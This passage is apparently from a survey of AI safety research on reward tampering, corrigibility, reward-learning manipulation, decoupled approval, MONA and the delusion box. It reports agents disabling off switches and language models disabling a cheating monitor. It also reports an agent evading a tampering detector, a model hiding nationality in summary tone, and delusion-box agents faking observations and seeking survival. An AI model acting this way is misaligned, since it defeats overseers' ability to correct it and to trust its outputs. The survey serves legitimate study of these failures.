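Everitt and colleagues make one claim about each kind of current-reward planner. Claim 2 is that the only instrumental goal a TI-considering planner may have for its reward function is to preserve it. A change counts as preservation if whatever is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one, so doubling both parameters would count. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring planner has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

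Both claims follow from the absence of certain paths in a causal influence diagram, so they hold only if the corresponding causal influences don't exist in the world. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues covered these requirements with a single condition, modification-independence, which the later paper splits into three assumptions. Claim 2 requires all three, and Claim 3 requires the reward function to be private and state-based.

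A reward function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It is not private if others can read it and respond to it, as the paperclip maker's programmers could. Suppose a gatekeeper on the board opens a shortcut to the goal area for any agent whose diamond parameter is +1. A TI-ignoring planner with the original function may now have an incentive to flip the parameter, because it expects to carry only rocks through the open gate. But after the flip, it will carry diamonds too.

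A reward function is *uninformative* if knowing it doesn't help predict how the world will develop, given the current state and action. The assumption that reward functions are uninformative fails when people's wishes affect both the corrections they make and what they do themselves, as they often do. For example, a cleaning robot could double every weight in its reward function, without changing its preferences, and watch which weights the owner changes back. This may show which rooms the owner cares about, and so which rooms the owner will soon clean without help. A TI-considering robot could have a reason to edit its reward function just to see how the owner reacts. Claim 3 doesn't need the assumption, because a TI-ignoring planner assumes that it will not observe its future reward functions.

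A reward function is *state-based* if the reward for a predicted step depends on the state at that step and not on the reward function in place at that step. Suppose an owner gives the robot an extra point whenever it runs the newest version of its settings file. The robot then has a reason to write a newer version, even though it scores every predicted future with its current reward function.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts, and they suggest judging case by case how far the assumptions fail and what the consequences are.

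### Protecting the reward function or leaving it open

The TI-ignoring planner has looked better so far because the starting function was wrong and the user was right. Suppose the agent starts with the intended function, and the shortest route to the diamond crosses the diamond's parameter tile. The TI-ignoring planner expects 7 diamond-steps by this route and 6 by a detour, so it steps on the tile. From then on, the agent loses a point per step for either object in the goal area, so it does best by its new function if it leaves the area empty. A TI-considering planner predicts this, scores the shortcut at 0 and takes the detour.

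Everitt and colleagues say the choice of planner depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it. Neither planner provides both, because the pseudo-code represents corrections and accidents alike, as changes in Θ. The designers know that the user tile is legitimate and the parameter tiles are not, but this knowledge appears only in their definition of tampering.

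Leaving the reward function open to change can also waste work, because a current-reward planner pursues a different objective whenever the function changes and may undo what it has done. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that spends several steps moving rocks into the goal area, receives a correction and then pushes the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. This is an example of time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering planner can avoid it by preventing the correction, while a TI-ignoring planner does nothing to limit the waste, even if the user has announced that the correction will come tomorrow. Undoing a delivery only wastes time, but if the agent had crushed a diamond to get at a rock, the correction would have come too late to save the diamond.

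An agent could also plan for the correction it expects without trying to prevent it. The next section describes two attempts to build such agents, counterfactual reward and direct learning of the intended reward function.

### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

Many reinforcement learning agents learn from experience how much reward tends to follow each action, rather than planning with an explicit model. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be TI-ignoring by nature, and that some variants of Sarsa, another standard learning algorithm, may be TI-considering. Part of their evidence comes from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which studied agents whose chosen actions are not always the ones carried out.

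Overriding an agent's actions presents a similar problem to changing its reward function. If the agent will hold a different reward function tomorrow, it will take a different action from the one it would choose today, just as if a supervisor had stepped in. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning ignores interruptions but ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to overrides of any kind. Their model adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to a Markov decision process, giving the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor.

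The algorithms all estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, each one moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′
- Virtual Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where the agent draws a′ from its own policy
- Empirical Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually carried out

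Only empirical Sarsa uses the next action carried out in its target. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal values for a world without overrides, as long as every action keeps occurring in every state. Virtual Sarsa does too, if its policy also approaches always taking the action with the highest estimated value. Both algorithms learn to act as if no one will override them, even though they are overridden throughout training.

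Empirical Sarsa learns values that include later overrides, but it picks its current action as if that action would not be overridden. It may never settle on a policy. In one example, the supervisor intervenes only if the policy is certain to choose action 3, and substitutes action 2. Action 1 has a value of 2 and action 2 has a value of −2. The value of action 3 is above 2 as long as the policy is not certain to choose it, so the agent should always choose it. But once it always does, the overrides lower the value of action 3 to −0.8, and the agent should switch to action 1.

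*Evolution strategies*, by contrast, try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward, so they respond to both current and future overrides.

### Exploiting a flaw under supervision

Langlois and Everitt built a test in which a supervisor checks the agent in simulation. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other setting. In either setting it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. When the agent reaches the real task, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task, which gives the agent a reward of −3.

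Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its 10-million-step training runs. The last column gives the expected reward per episode, calculated from the numbers above.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
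| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The supervisor repeatedly caught Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, but they never adapted. When the supervisor intervenes, the action carried out is "abort", so both algorithms assign the −3 to aborting. Their estimated value for exploiting the real task stays at 3, because exploration occasionally changes the simulated action and allows an exploit to succeed. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the real task. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

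None of the four algorithms learned the honest policy, which would choose reality, always complete the task and earn 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are still the most desirable of the four, because the overseer can tell from their behaviour that the reward function is wrong. The policy learned by evolution strategies collects the most reward, but its behaviour doesn't reveal the flaw.

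They also used two gridworlds that Jan Leike and colleagues had designed in 2017. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the way gives a small reward, but after drinking it the agent takes a random action 90% of the time. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky and disabled the off switch. This is the choice between openness and protection again, since an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's override also ignores damage to itself. (Virtual Sarsa was less stable than this suggests: in the off-switch gridworld, individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies, and Langlois and Everitt blame the fixed learning rate they used there.)

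Designers can sometimes avoid this choice by deciding what the algorithm records. If Q-learning records the action it *chose* after drinking, instead of the random action that replaced it, the algorithm treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. The designers can do this for the whisky and still record the supervisor's overrides as overrides. However, they have to know in advance how to classify each kind of interference, and the method works only if the interference depends on what the policy does in the current state. It doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the policy's behaviour in other states, as in the simulation test.

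Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which equation it satisfies once it has finished learning. Leike and colleagues had instead suggested that these results arose because Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy*. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and ignores overrides as Q-learning does, so this distinction does not predict the behaviour.

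The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. They don't extend to neural networks or to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in the direction that increases reward. Langlois and Everitt tried one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in a small extra test where a supervisor favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE behaved unlike all the other algorithms and earned the least reward, which they left to future work to explain.

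### Later work on overrides and corrections

*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the diagram for overridden actions. Langlois and Everitt had drawn an arrow from the override rule to the policy, which could suggest that the agent observes an override before it acts. In the new version, each decision depends only on the state. The paper also notes that ignoring what one knows about overrides is generally suboptimal. An agent designed to ignore them therefore generally gives up some reward, and a search for the highest-scoring policy, like the one by evolution strategies, will tend to favor agents that take overrides into account.

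An agent with no incentive to resist an override may still perform badly after one. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the model of Langlois and Everitt to a simulated drone that sees only part of its surroundings and stores a summary of the past in a recurrent neural network. While a supervisor steers, the network keeps updating this memory from manoeuvres it didn't choose. After the drone regained control, its memory contained less usable information about the task and its risk of collision was higher. The best of three redesigned networks had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard one and did no worse on uninterrupted flights.

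*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) looks for goals that give an agent no reason to avoid corrections and don't reduce its performance when none arrive. The agent can refuse any correction without penalty. Hudson then replaces its goal with a reward for the current action alone. This reward equals the total that the agent would expect under its original goal if it refused corrections, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. On the board of rocks and diamonds, crossing the user tile would be worth 7 if the agent refuses the correction and 7 + δ if it accepts. Walking around the user would be worth 6 or 6 + δ. The agent therefore crosses the tile and accepts the correction. It behaves like a TI-ignoring planner, but the 7 is now a correct prediction of the total reward it would get if it refused.

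Two of Hudson's conditions resemble conditions behind Claims 2 and 3. The original goal must not value the reward function for its own sake, which corresponds to being state-based. The performance guarantee also requires that two agents taking the same action bring about the same outcomes, whatever their goals, which corresponds to privacy. A third condition is that every way of avoiding a correction, other than refusing it, must have at least a small downside for the agent, since the transformation doesn't discourage those that have none.

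In one of Hudson's gridworlds, the agent has to accept shutdown requests from a designated source and disable those from another. Agents trained with the transformation usually did both. Agents trained in the standard way almost never did, and neither did agents that received extra reward for updates or were hard-coded to accept them. In a second gridworld, agents given a large reward for updates did about as well as those trained with the transformation.

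Hudson also tested the idea on three language models through prompting alone. The models had to pass coding tests that were impossible to pass without cheating, and they would be shut down if a monitor caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time if their goal was to pass the tests, and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. They still cheated on about 92% of the tests with the transformed goal, because the transformation changed how they treated the monitor but not what they were trying to achieve.

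## Letting people correct the reward function without steering them

If people are still teaching an agent its reward function, that function will change. Neither kind of current-reward planner handles this well. A TI-considering planner may try to stop the lessons, and a TI-ignoring planner accepts them but doesn't prepare for them. An agent could instead predict its later reward function and plan for that one, but then it may choose actions for their effect on what people teach it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a reward function written in an envelope. If an agent has to maximize whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. It couldn't do this if it had to maximize the function somebody wrote there an hour ago, which it could only find out.

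In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, an agent gains by hacking whatever supplies its reward, and current-reward planning solves this. The hard problem appears when the utility function has to refer to what a human wants. Designers must then define "how much the human likes the plan", and the agent can usually manipulate whatever they define. Tom Everitt has equated the easy problem with reward-function tampering and the hard one with feedback tampering. The match is inexact because he defines feedback tampering as a kind of reward-function tampering. But the hard problem needs a different remedy, since the agent can't ignore the people whose answers it needs.

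### How an agent can rig its lessons

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. The reward function R_B rewards becoming a banker, and R_D rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the child can expect a reward of 10 under R_B but only 1 under R_D. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother.

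Now suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either function. The child still asks her, because the easier goal then yields 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than 1. Yet asking her is worse under both functions, yielding 9 instead of 10 under R_B and 0 instead of 1 under R_D.

In general, a learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h. The process is *riggable* if the agent's policy π can change the reward function that it expects to learn on average,

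Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R, summed over h and R.

If this average is the same for every policy, at every point in the history, the process is *unriggable*. A stronger condition is that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the agent's history can reveal but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over μ.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. If the child knows that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, asking either parent reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the child's choice of parent doesn't change the odds. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.

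An agent can also exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if its own side *loses*. "White wins" and "black wins" are still equally likely to become its goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

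Unriggability rules out the child's certain loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, and that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions. They also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the equivalent process can be strange. For the child with two independent parents, it assigns the function 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D, which neither parent asked for, when both would say "banker".

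### Forbidding actions that slant the evidence

One way to stop rigging is to restrict the agent's actions. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes *value reinforcement learning*, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state s. A supervisor judges s by the true utility function and sends a reward. If the agent has tampered with its sensor, the reward r it receives differs from the one the supervisor sent.

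The agent has two ways to predict the reward r. B(r | s) is its forecast of what the sensor will report in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability of r if the sensor were accurate. The agent calculates it by adding up the prior probabilities C(u) of all the utility functions u that assign r to this state. The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward and every state the action might lead to.

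The agent scores actions with the utility functions it will believe in after it has seen the reward:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s), summed over s, r and u.

By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) equals C(u)/C(r | s) if u assigns r to the state, and 0 otherwise. For a permitted action, B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel, which leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over s and u.

The reward signal no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but choosing a permitted action doesn't by itself change its expected beliefs about utility. Everitt and Hutter compare this to opening a fridge, where deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you whether there is milk, although seeing the milk should.

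In the chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a function that scores a loss at +1. Both score the neutral position at 0. Without the constraint, the agent's best plan is to lose and fix the sensor at 1. The agent would take a reward of 1 after a loss as proof that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1. The constraint forbids the plan because a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B but only 1/3 under C. Losing without tampering with the sensor is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

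The designers must supply a set of utility functions and a prior C(u) that agrees with B wherever the sensor is accurate, but they don't have to list the actions that count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states in which the sensor is certainly accurate and solving a set of linear equations for the prior. In a toy model with 20 states, seven reward levels and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary agent in this model always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. The constrained agent could usually choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

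But the constraint only compares probabilities, so the agent can satisfy it and still tamper with the sensor. In the chess example, the agent is allowed to fix the sensor at 0 and go to the neutral position, where a working sensor would also report 0. If the two utility functions were equally likely, the agent could also reverse the sign of every reward, and would then learn the opposite of the truth. It has no reason to do this when it makes only one choice, but the coin-flip example shows how it could have one in a longer game. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend the result to many choices and what happens if B and C agree only approximately.

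### Treating corrections as evidence

Everitt and colleagues discuss a second approach, *direct learning*, in which the agent maximizes the intended reward function Θ_* without ever observing it:

E[ Σ R(S_t; Θ_*) ].

The agent treats whatever the user says or does as data D_t and uses it only as evidence about the intended reward function Θ_*. The designers specify a prior P(Θ_*) and a likelihood P(D_{t+1} | Θ_*, S_t, A_t). The likelihood is the probability of each piece of data under each possible intended function, given the state and the agent's latest action. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

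Suppose an agent on the board of rocks and diamonds thinks the user is equally likely to want either, and the user names the right one 95% of the time. If the user says "diamonds", the agent's probability for diamonds rises to 0.95. If the agent forges a message that says "rocks", the probability stays at 0.5, because the message would have read the same whatever the user wanted. The agent therefore gains nothing by forging it. A real answer is valuable, so the agent visits the user as soon as possible, even if the user tile is off its route, whereas the TI-ignoring planner would not make the detour.

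This reasoning depends on a correct likelihood. If the designers forget about forgery and treat every message as 95% reliable, the agent will treat a message it wrote itself as just as informative as the user's answer. It can't detect the mistake from experience, because it never observes Θ_* or the rewards that Θ_* assigns. One proposal derives the likelihood by assuming that the user pursues the intended task roughly rationally. But data that the agent has tampered with may not resemble a rational user's actions. If the likelihood instead wrongly implies that a correction carries no information, the agent will ignore the correction even though the user is right.

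Everitt and colleagues conclude that, with a correct likelihood and under assumptions like those in the previous section, the agent can have only one instrumental goal for the user's data: to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but the agent could also pursue it by forcibly interrogating the user. Its objective discourages interrogation only through its estimate of how much the user would mind, which it is still trying to learn.

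### What people would have said

A third approach is for the agent to maximize the reward function that the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but its own message gives no information about what would otherwise have been there.

To build such a *counterfactual reward function*, the designers choose a fixed safe policy π_safe that has little influence on people. For each possible environment μ, the agent works out which histories π_safe would have produced and what reward function people would have taught it:

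P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π_safe, μ) P(R | h), summed over h.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the agent's actual policy, so this construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. On the board of rocks and diamonds, π_safe might be to go to the user and stay there. If the agent knows how the user makes corrections, it can predict that following π_safe would have led to a reward function for diamonds, so it can collect diamonds without visiting the user.

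Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in a gridworld version of the career example. Money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, a stethoscope gives 1 under R_D, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and averages the two functions if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to walk to the mother, so its reward function is whatever she would say. The "true" rewards in the table also use her answer. Both agents used Q-learning, with their beliefs about the right career included in the state.

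| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
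| Both will give the same answer | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it already knows. In the second row, it avoids a question because it knows the answer. As long as it doesn't ask, it can value the money at half of 10, but asking would replace this with a goal worth at most 1. In the third row, it goes to the father because he is closer.

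The counterfactual design doesn't require the designers to specify a likelihood, because the agent can learn how people react, provided they would react to the same things in the same way under π_safe. The designers still have to choose π_safe and define what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The agent may also ignore a real correction. If it crushes a diamond and the user responds with a new rule, the agent has no reason to adopt the rule unless the user would also have introduced it under π_safe.

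Direct and counterfactual learners have an advantage over TI-ignoring planners because they plan for what the user may want later. An agent that thinks the user may want diamonds tomorrow has a reason not to crush one today. Both designs can require a lot of computation, though, and people must settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

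Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans with its current *learning process* and ignores the possibility that people will change it. The agent then has no reason to resist such a change. If the learning process causes problems, the user can replace it with one that returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into a TI-ignoring planner.

### Approval that doesn't reward tampering

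People can also judge single actions instead of teaching the agent a goal to plan for. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes *approval-directed* agents, which take whichever action a human would approve of most, without planning to maximize approval over time. Demski raises two problems with them: designers need a trustworthy model of human judgement, and agents that plan ahead have an obvious advantage over them.

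An agent can also tamper with approval. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, address this by having the policy draw two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and only that feedback changes the policy.

For example, suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the next feedback. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With decoupling, if the policy currently picks each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action. The average feedback is then 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so the policy shifts towards working.

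The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible query. If an agent persuades its supervisor to favour one action, it raises the feedback on that action more than on the others, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world for studying tampering. Feedback passes through registers, each made of two blocks whose distance apart encodes the number the agent receives. The agent can corrupt its feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

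| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

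Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. The approval agents considered only the current step, so they tampered when they came across a register on their way to the apples but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients the tampering rate fell to that of the agent trained on incorruptible rewards.

The detector had caught every tampering episode by a standard agent that it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

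The results are averages over two training runs. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, rather than from a human supervisor. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent will corrupt good approval, but not whether people could provide it.

### Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the short-sighted part of this approach. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of all later rewards. MONA adjusts it to increase only

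r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can thus learn to take steps towards distant goals, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on its present reward and approval, but none on later states and rewards, so it has no reason to prepare a trick for a later step. It may still have a reason to make the overseer overrate its present action, so MONA doesn't remove one-step feedback tampering. The approval agents in REALab that grabbed nearby registers had the same weakness.

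In one test, an agent in a gridworld has to push a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. There are two boxes, and the agent can use one to block the camera's view and then push both into the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues set the approval using the values that a well-behaved policy assigns to each situation.

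The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it did the task well without blocking the camera. Designers would have to find that horizon, and the researchers in this test already knew what good behaviour looked like.

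Two further experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on their correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

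In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary and scored higher than it could have without that information. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

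The method failed when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues passed the summaries to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the success of its decisions as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model. Overseers must therefore judge whether an action *seems* good, without checking how it turned out. They must also divide the task into steps small enough to judge accurately, because MONA doesn't prevent misbehaviour within a single step. In the programming test, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

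MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve the move in advance would probably have rejected it.

### When the user's preferences change

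Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed intended task, but people's preferences change, and an assistant used daily may contribute to the change. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that maximizes its user's reported satisfaction. Over time, it may make the user easier to satisfy, for example by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. Uesato and colleagues ask how to build an assistant that follows the user's *current* preferences and has no incentive to influence them. For a plan covering several months, designers have to decide which preferences count as current.

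Suppose a user now rates an evening of documentaries at 6 and an evening of quiz shows at 4. After a month of documentaries she would rate them at 7, and after a month of quiz shows she would rate those at 9. Without the assistant, she would take up the piano and lose interest in both.

If the assistant plans with its user's current preferences, it shows her documentaries. It gains nothing by changing her taste, but it may serve a taste that she would otherwise outgrow. A TI-considering assistant also has a reason to keep her taste from changing. A TI-ignoring assistant would follow her new taste each time she updated it, even if the assistant's own choices had accidentally caused the change.

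If the assistant plans with the preferences the user will have later, it chooses quiz shows for her, because 9 is more than 7. Like the child choosing a parent, the assistant picks the version of the user that is easiest to please. A user might accept such a change if she had asked for help acquiring a new taste, but the calculation is the same whether she asked or not.

With a counterfactual reward function, the assistant would pursue what the pianist would have wanted if she had never used it. It would have no incentive to manipulate her, but it would disregard everything she had learned with its help, including things she was glad to know. It would also have to predict how months of her life would have gone without it. A direct learner that assumes a fixed Θ_* has to interpret her new ratings as noise or as better evidence of what she wanted all along, even if she has changed her mind.

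An assistant that relies on approval can ask its user to approve each evening's plan and let her weigh her present tastes against her future ones. Her future tastes then count only to the extent that she foresees them and cares about them when she answers. If each quiz show makes the next one slightly more appealing, she could approve every step of a change that she would have rejected at the start.

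## The delusion box and utility defined over a world model

A robot that scores its plans with its current reward function can still gain by taping a picture over its camera lens, because the function takes the camera image as input. Ring and Orseau turned this weakness into a thought experiment in 2011. Their *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent and changes the agent's observations however the agent chooses.

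At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the *inner environment*, which is the world behind the box, and a program d_t to the box itself. The inner environment returns an observation x_t, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

o_t = d_t(x_t).

The box starts with a program that changes nothing. The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box likely enough for their arguments to hold. The inner environment can't read the program, so nothing in the world reacts to it.

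### Four agents and one box

Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box. All four are planners modeled on AIXI, so they consider every computable environment that fits their history. They differ in what they maximize and in which future steps count.

| Agent | Utility after each step | Steps that count | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
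| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, otherwise 0 | All steps, each worth half the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of its whole history | Only the step m steps ahead | No |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. With the box it can set its reward to 1 at every step, so using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which makes P r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box when

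P > P r̄ + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The agent uses the box once P exceeds 2/3 if honest work earns 0.5 per step, or about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. In practice it would probably switch at a lower P, because the calculation assumes that trying to use a box that doesn't exist earns nothing and that honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence to use the box. Suppose a series of n observations would satisfy its goal, while reaching the goal without the box takes l steps. Faking the observations is worth at least P × 2^(−n) and reaching the goal without the box is worth 2^(−l), so the agent uses the box when P > 2^(n−l). With n = 3 and l = 10, any P above 1/128 is enough.

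The argument about the prediction-seeking agent depends on how many mistakes a predictor makes before identifying its environment. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so an environment with prior probability ρ takes about −log₂ ρ mistakes to identify. A complicated world might have a prior of 2^(−1000) and take around a thousand. The set of all worlds that contain a delusion box is more probable than any one of them. If its prior is 2^(−20), the agent learns about the box after about twenty mistakes, long before it understands the world behind the box. It then programs the box to produce something perfectly predictable and blocks out the inner environment, which could only cause more mistakes.

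The knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite goal. It seeks a history that it considered very improbable, because such a history rules out the most environments. The output of its own program can't rule out any of the worlds that contain a box, so the agent has to look at the inner environment to learn which of them it is in. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*. They call their reasoning "arguments" in all four cases and reserve "proof" for stricter results.

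*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) adds that the agent may prefer real observations if the programs in the box can't generate random ones. Random noise is also improbable, so a box with a random number generator could satisfy this agent too. Noise in the world causes the same trouble. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that agents that maximize the entropy, or unpredictability, of their observations do poorly in stochastic environments because noise distracts them from finding out which environment they are in. Another kind of knowledge-seeking agent instead maximizes the information it expects to gain about its environment. But even without these faults, a knowledge-seeking agent would be of little use to someone who wants a particular task done, such as cleaning a floor.

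Ring and Orseau also consider what an agent does once it has the box. The reward-seeking agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see everything else. Suppose the world can overwrite the agent's code, and the only other program it might install is a "simpleton" that makes the box output 0. The agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its own code stays in place, so its optimal behaviour is the same as the survival agent's. The goal-seeking agent generally has to replace its observations to fake its goal, and then it can't see threats coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. They suggest it might also pursue its real goal if that isn't too dangerous.

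### Scoring the world behind the observations

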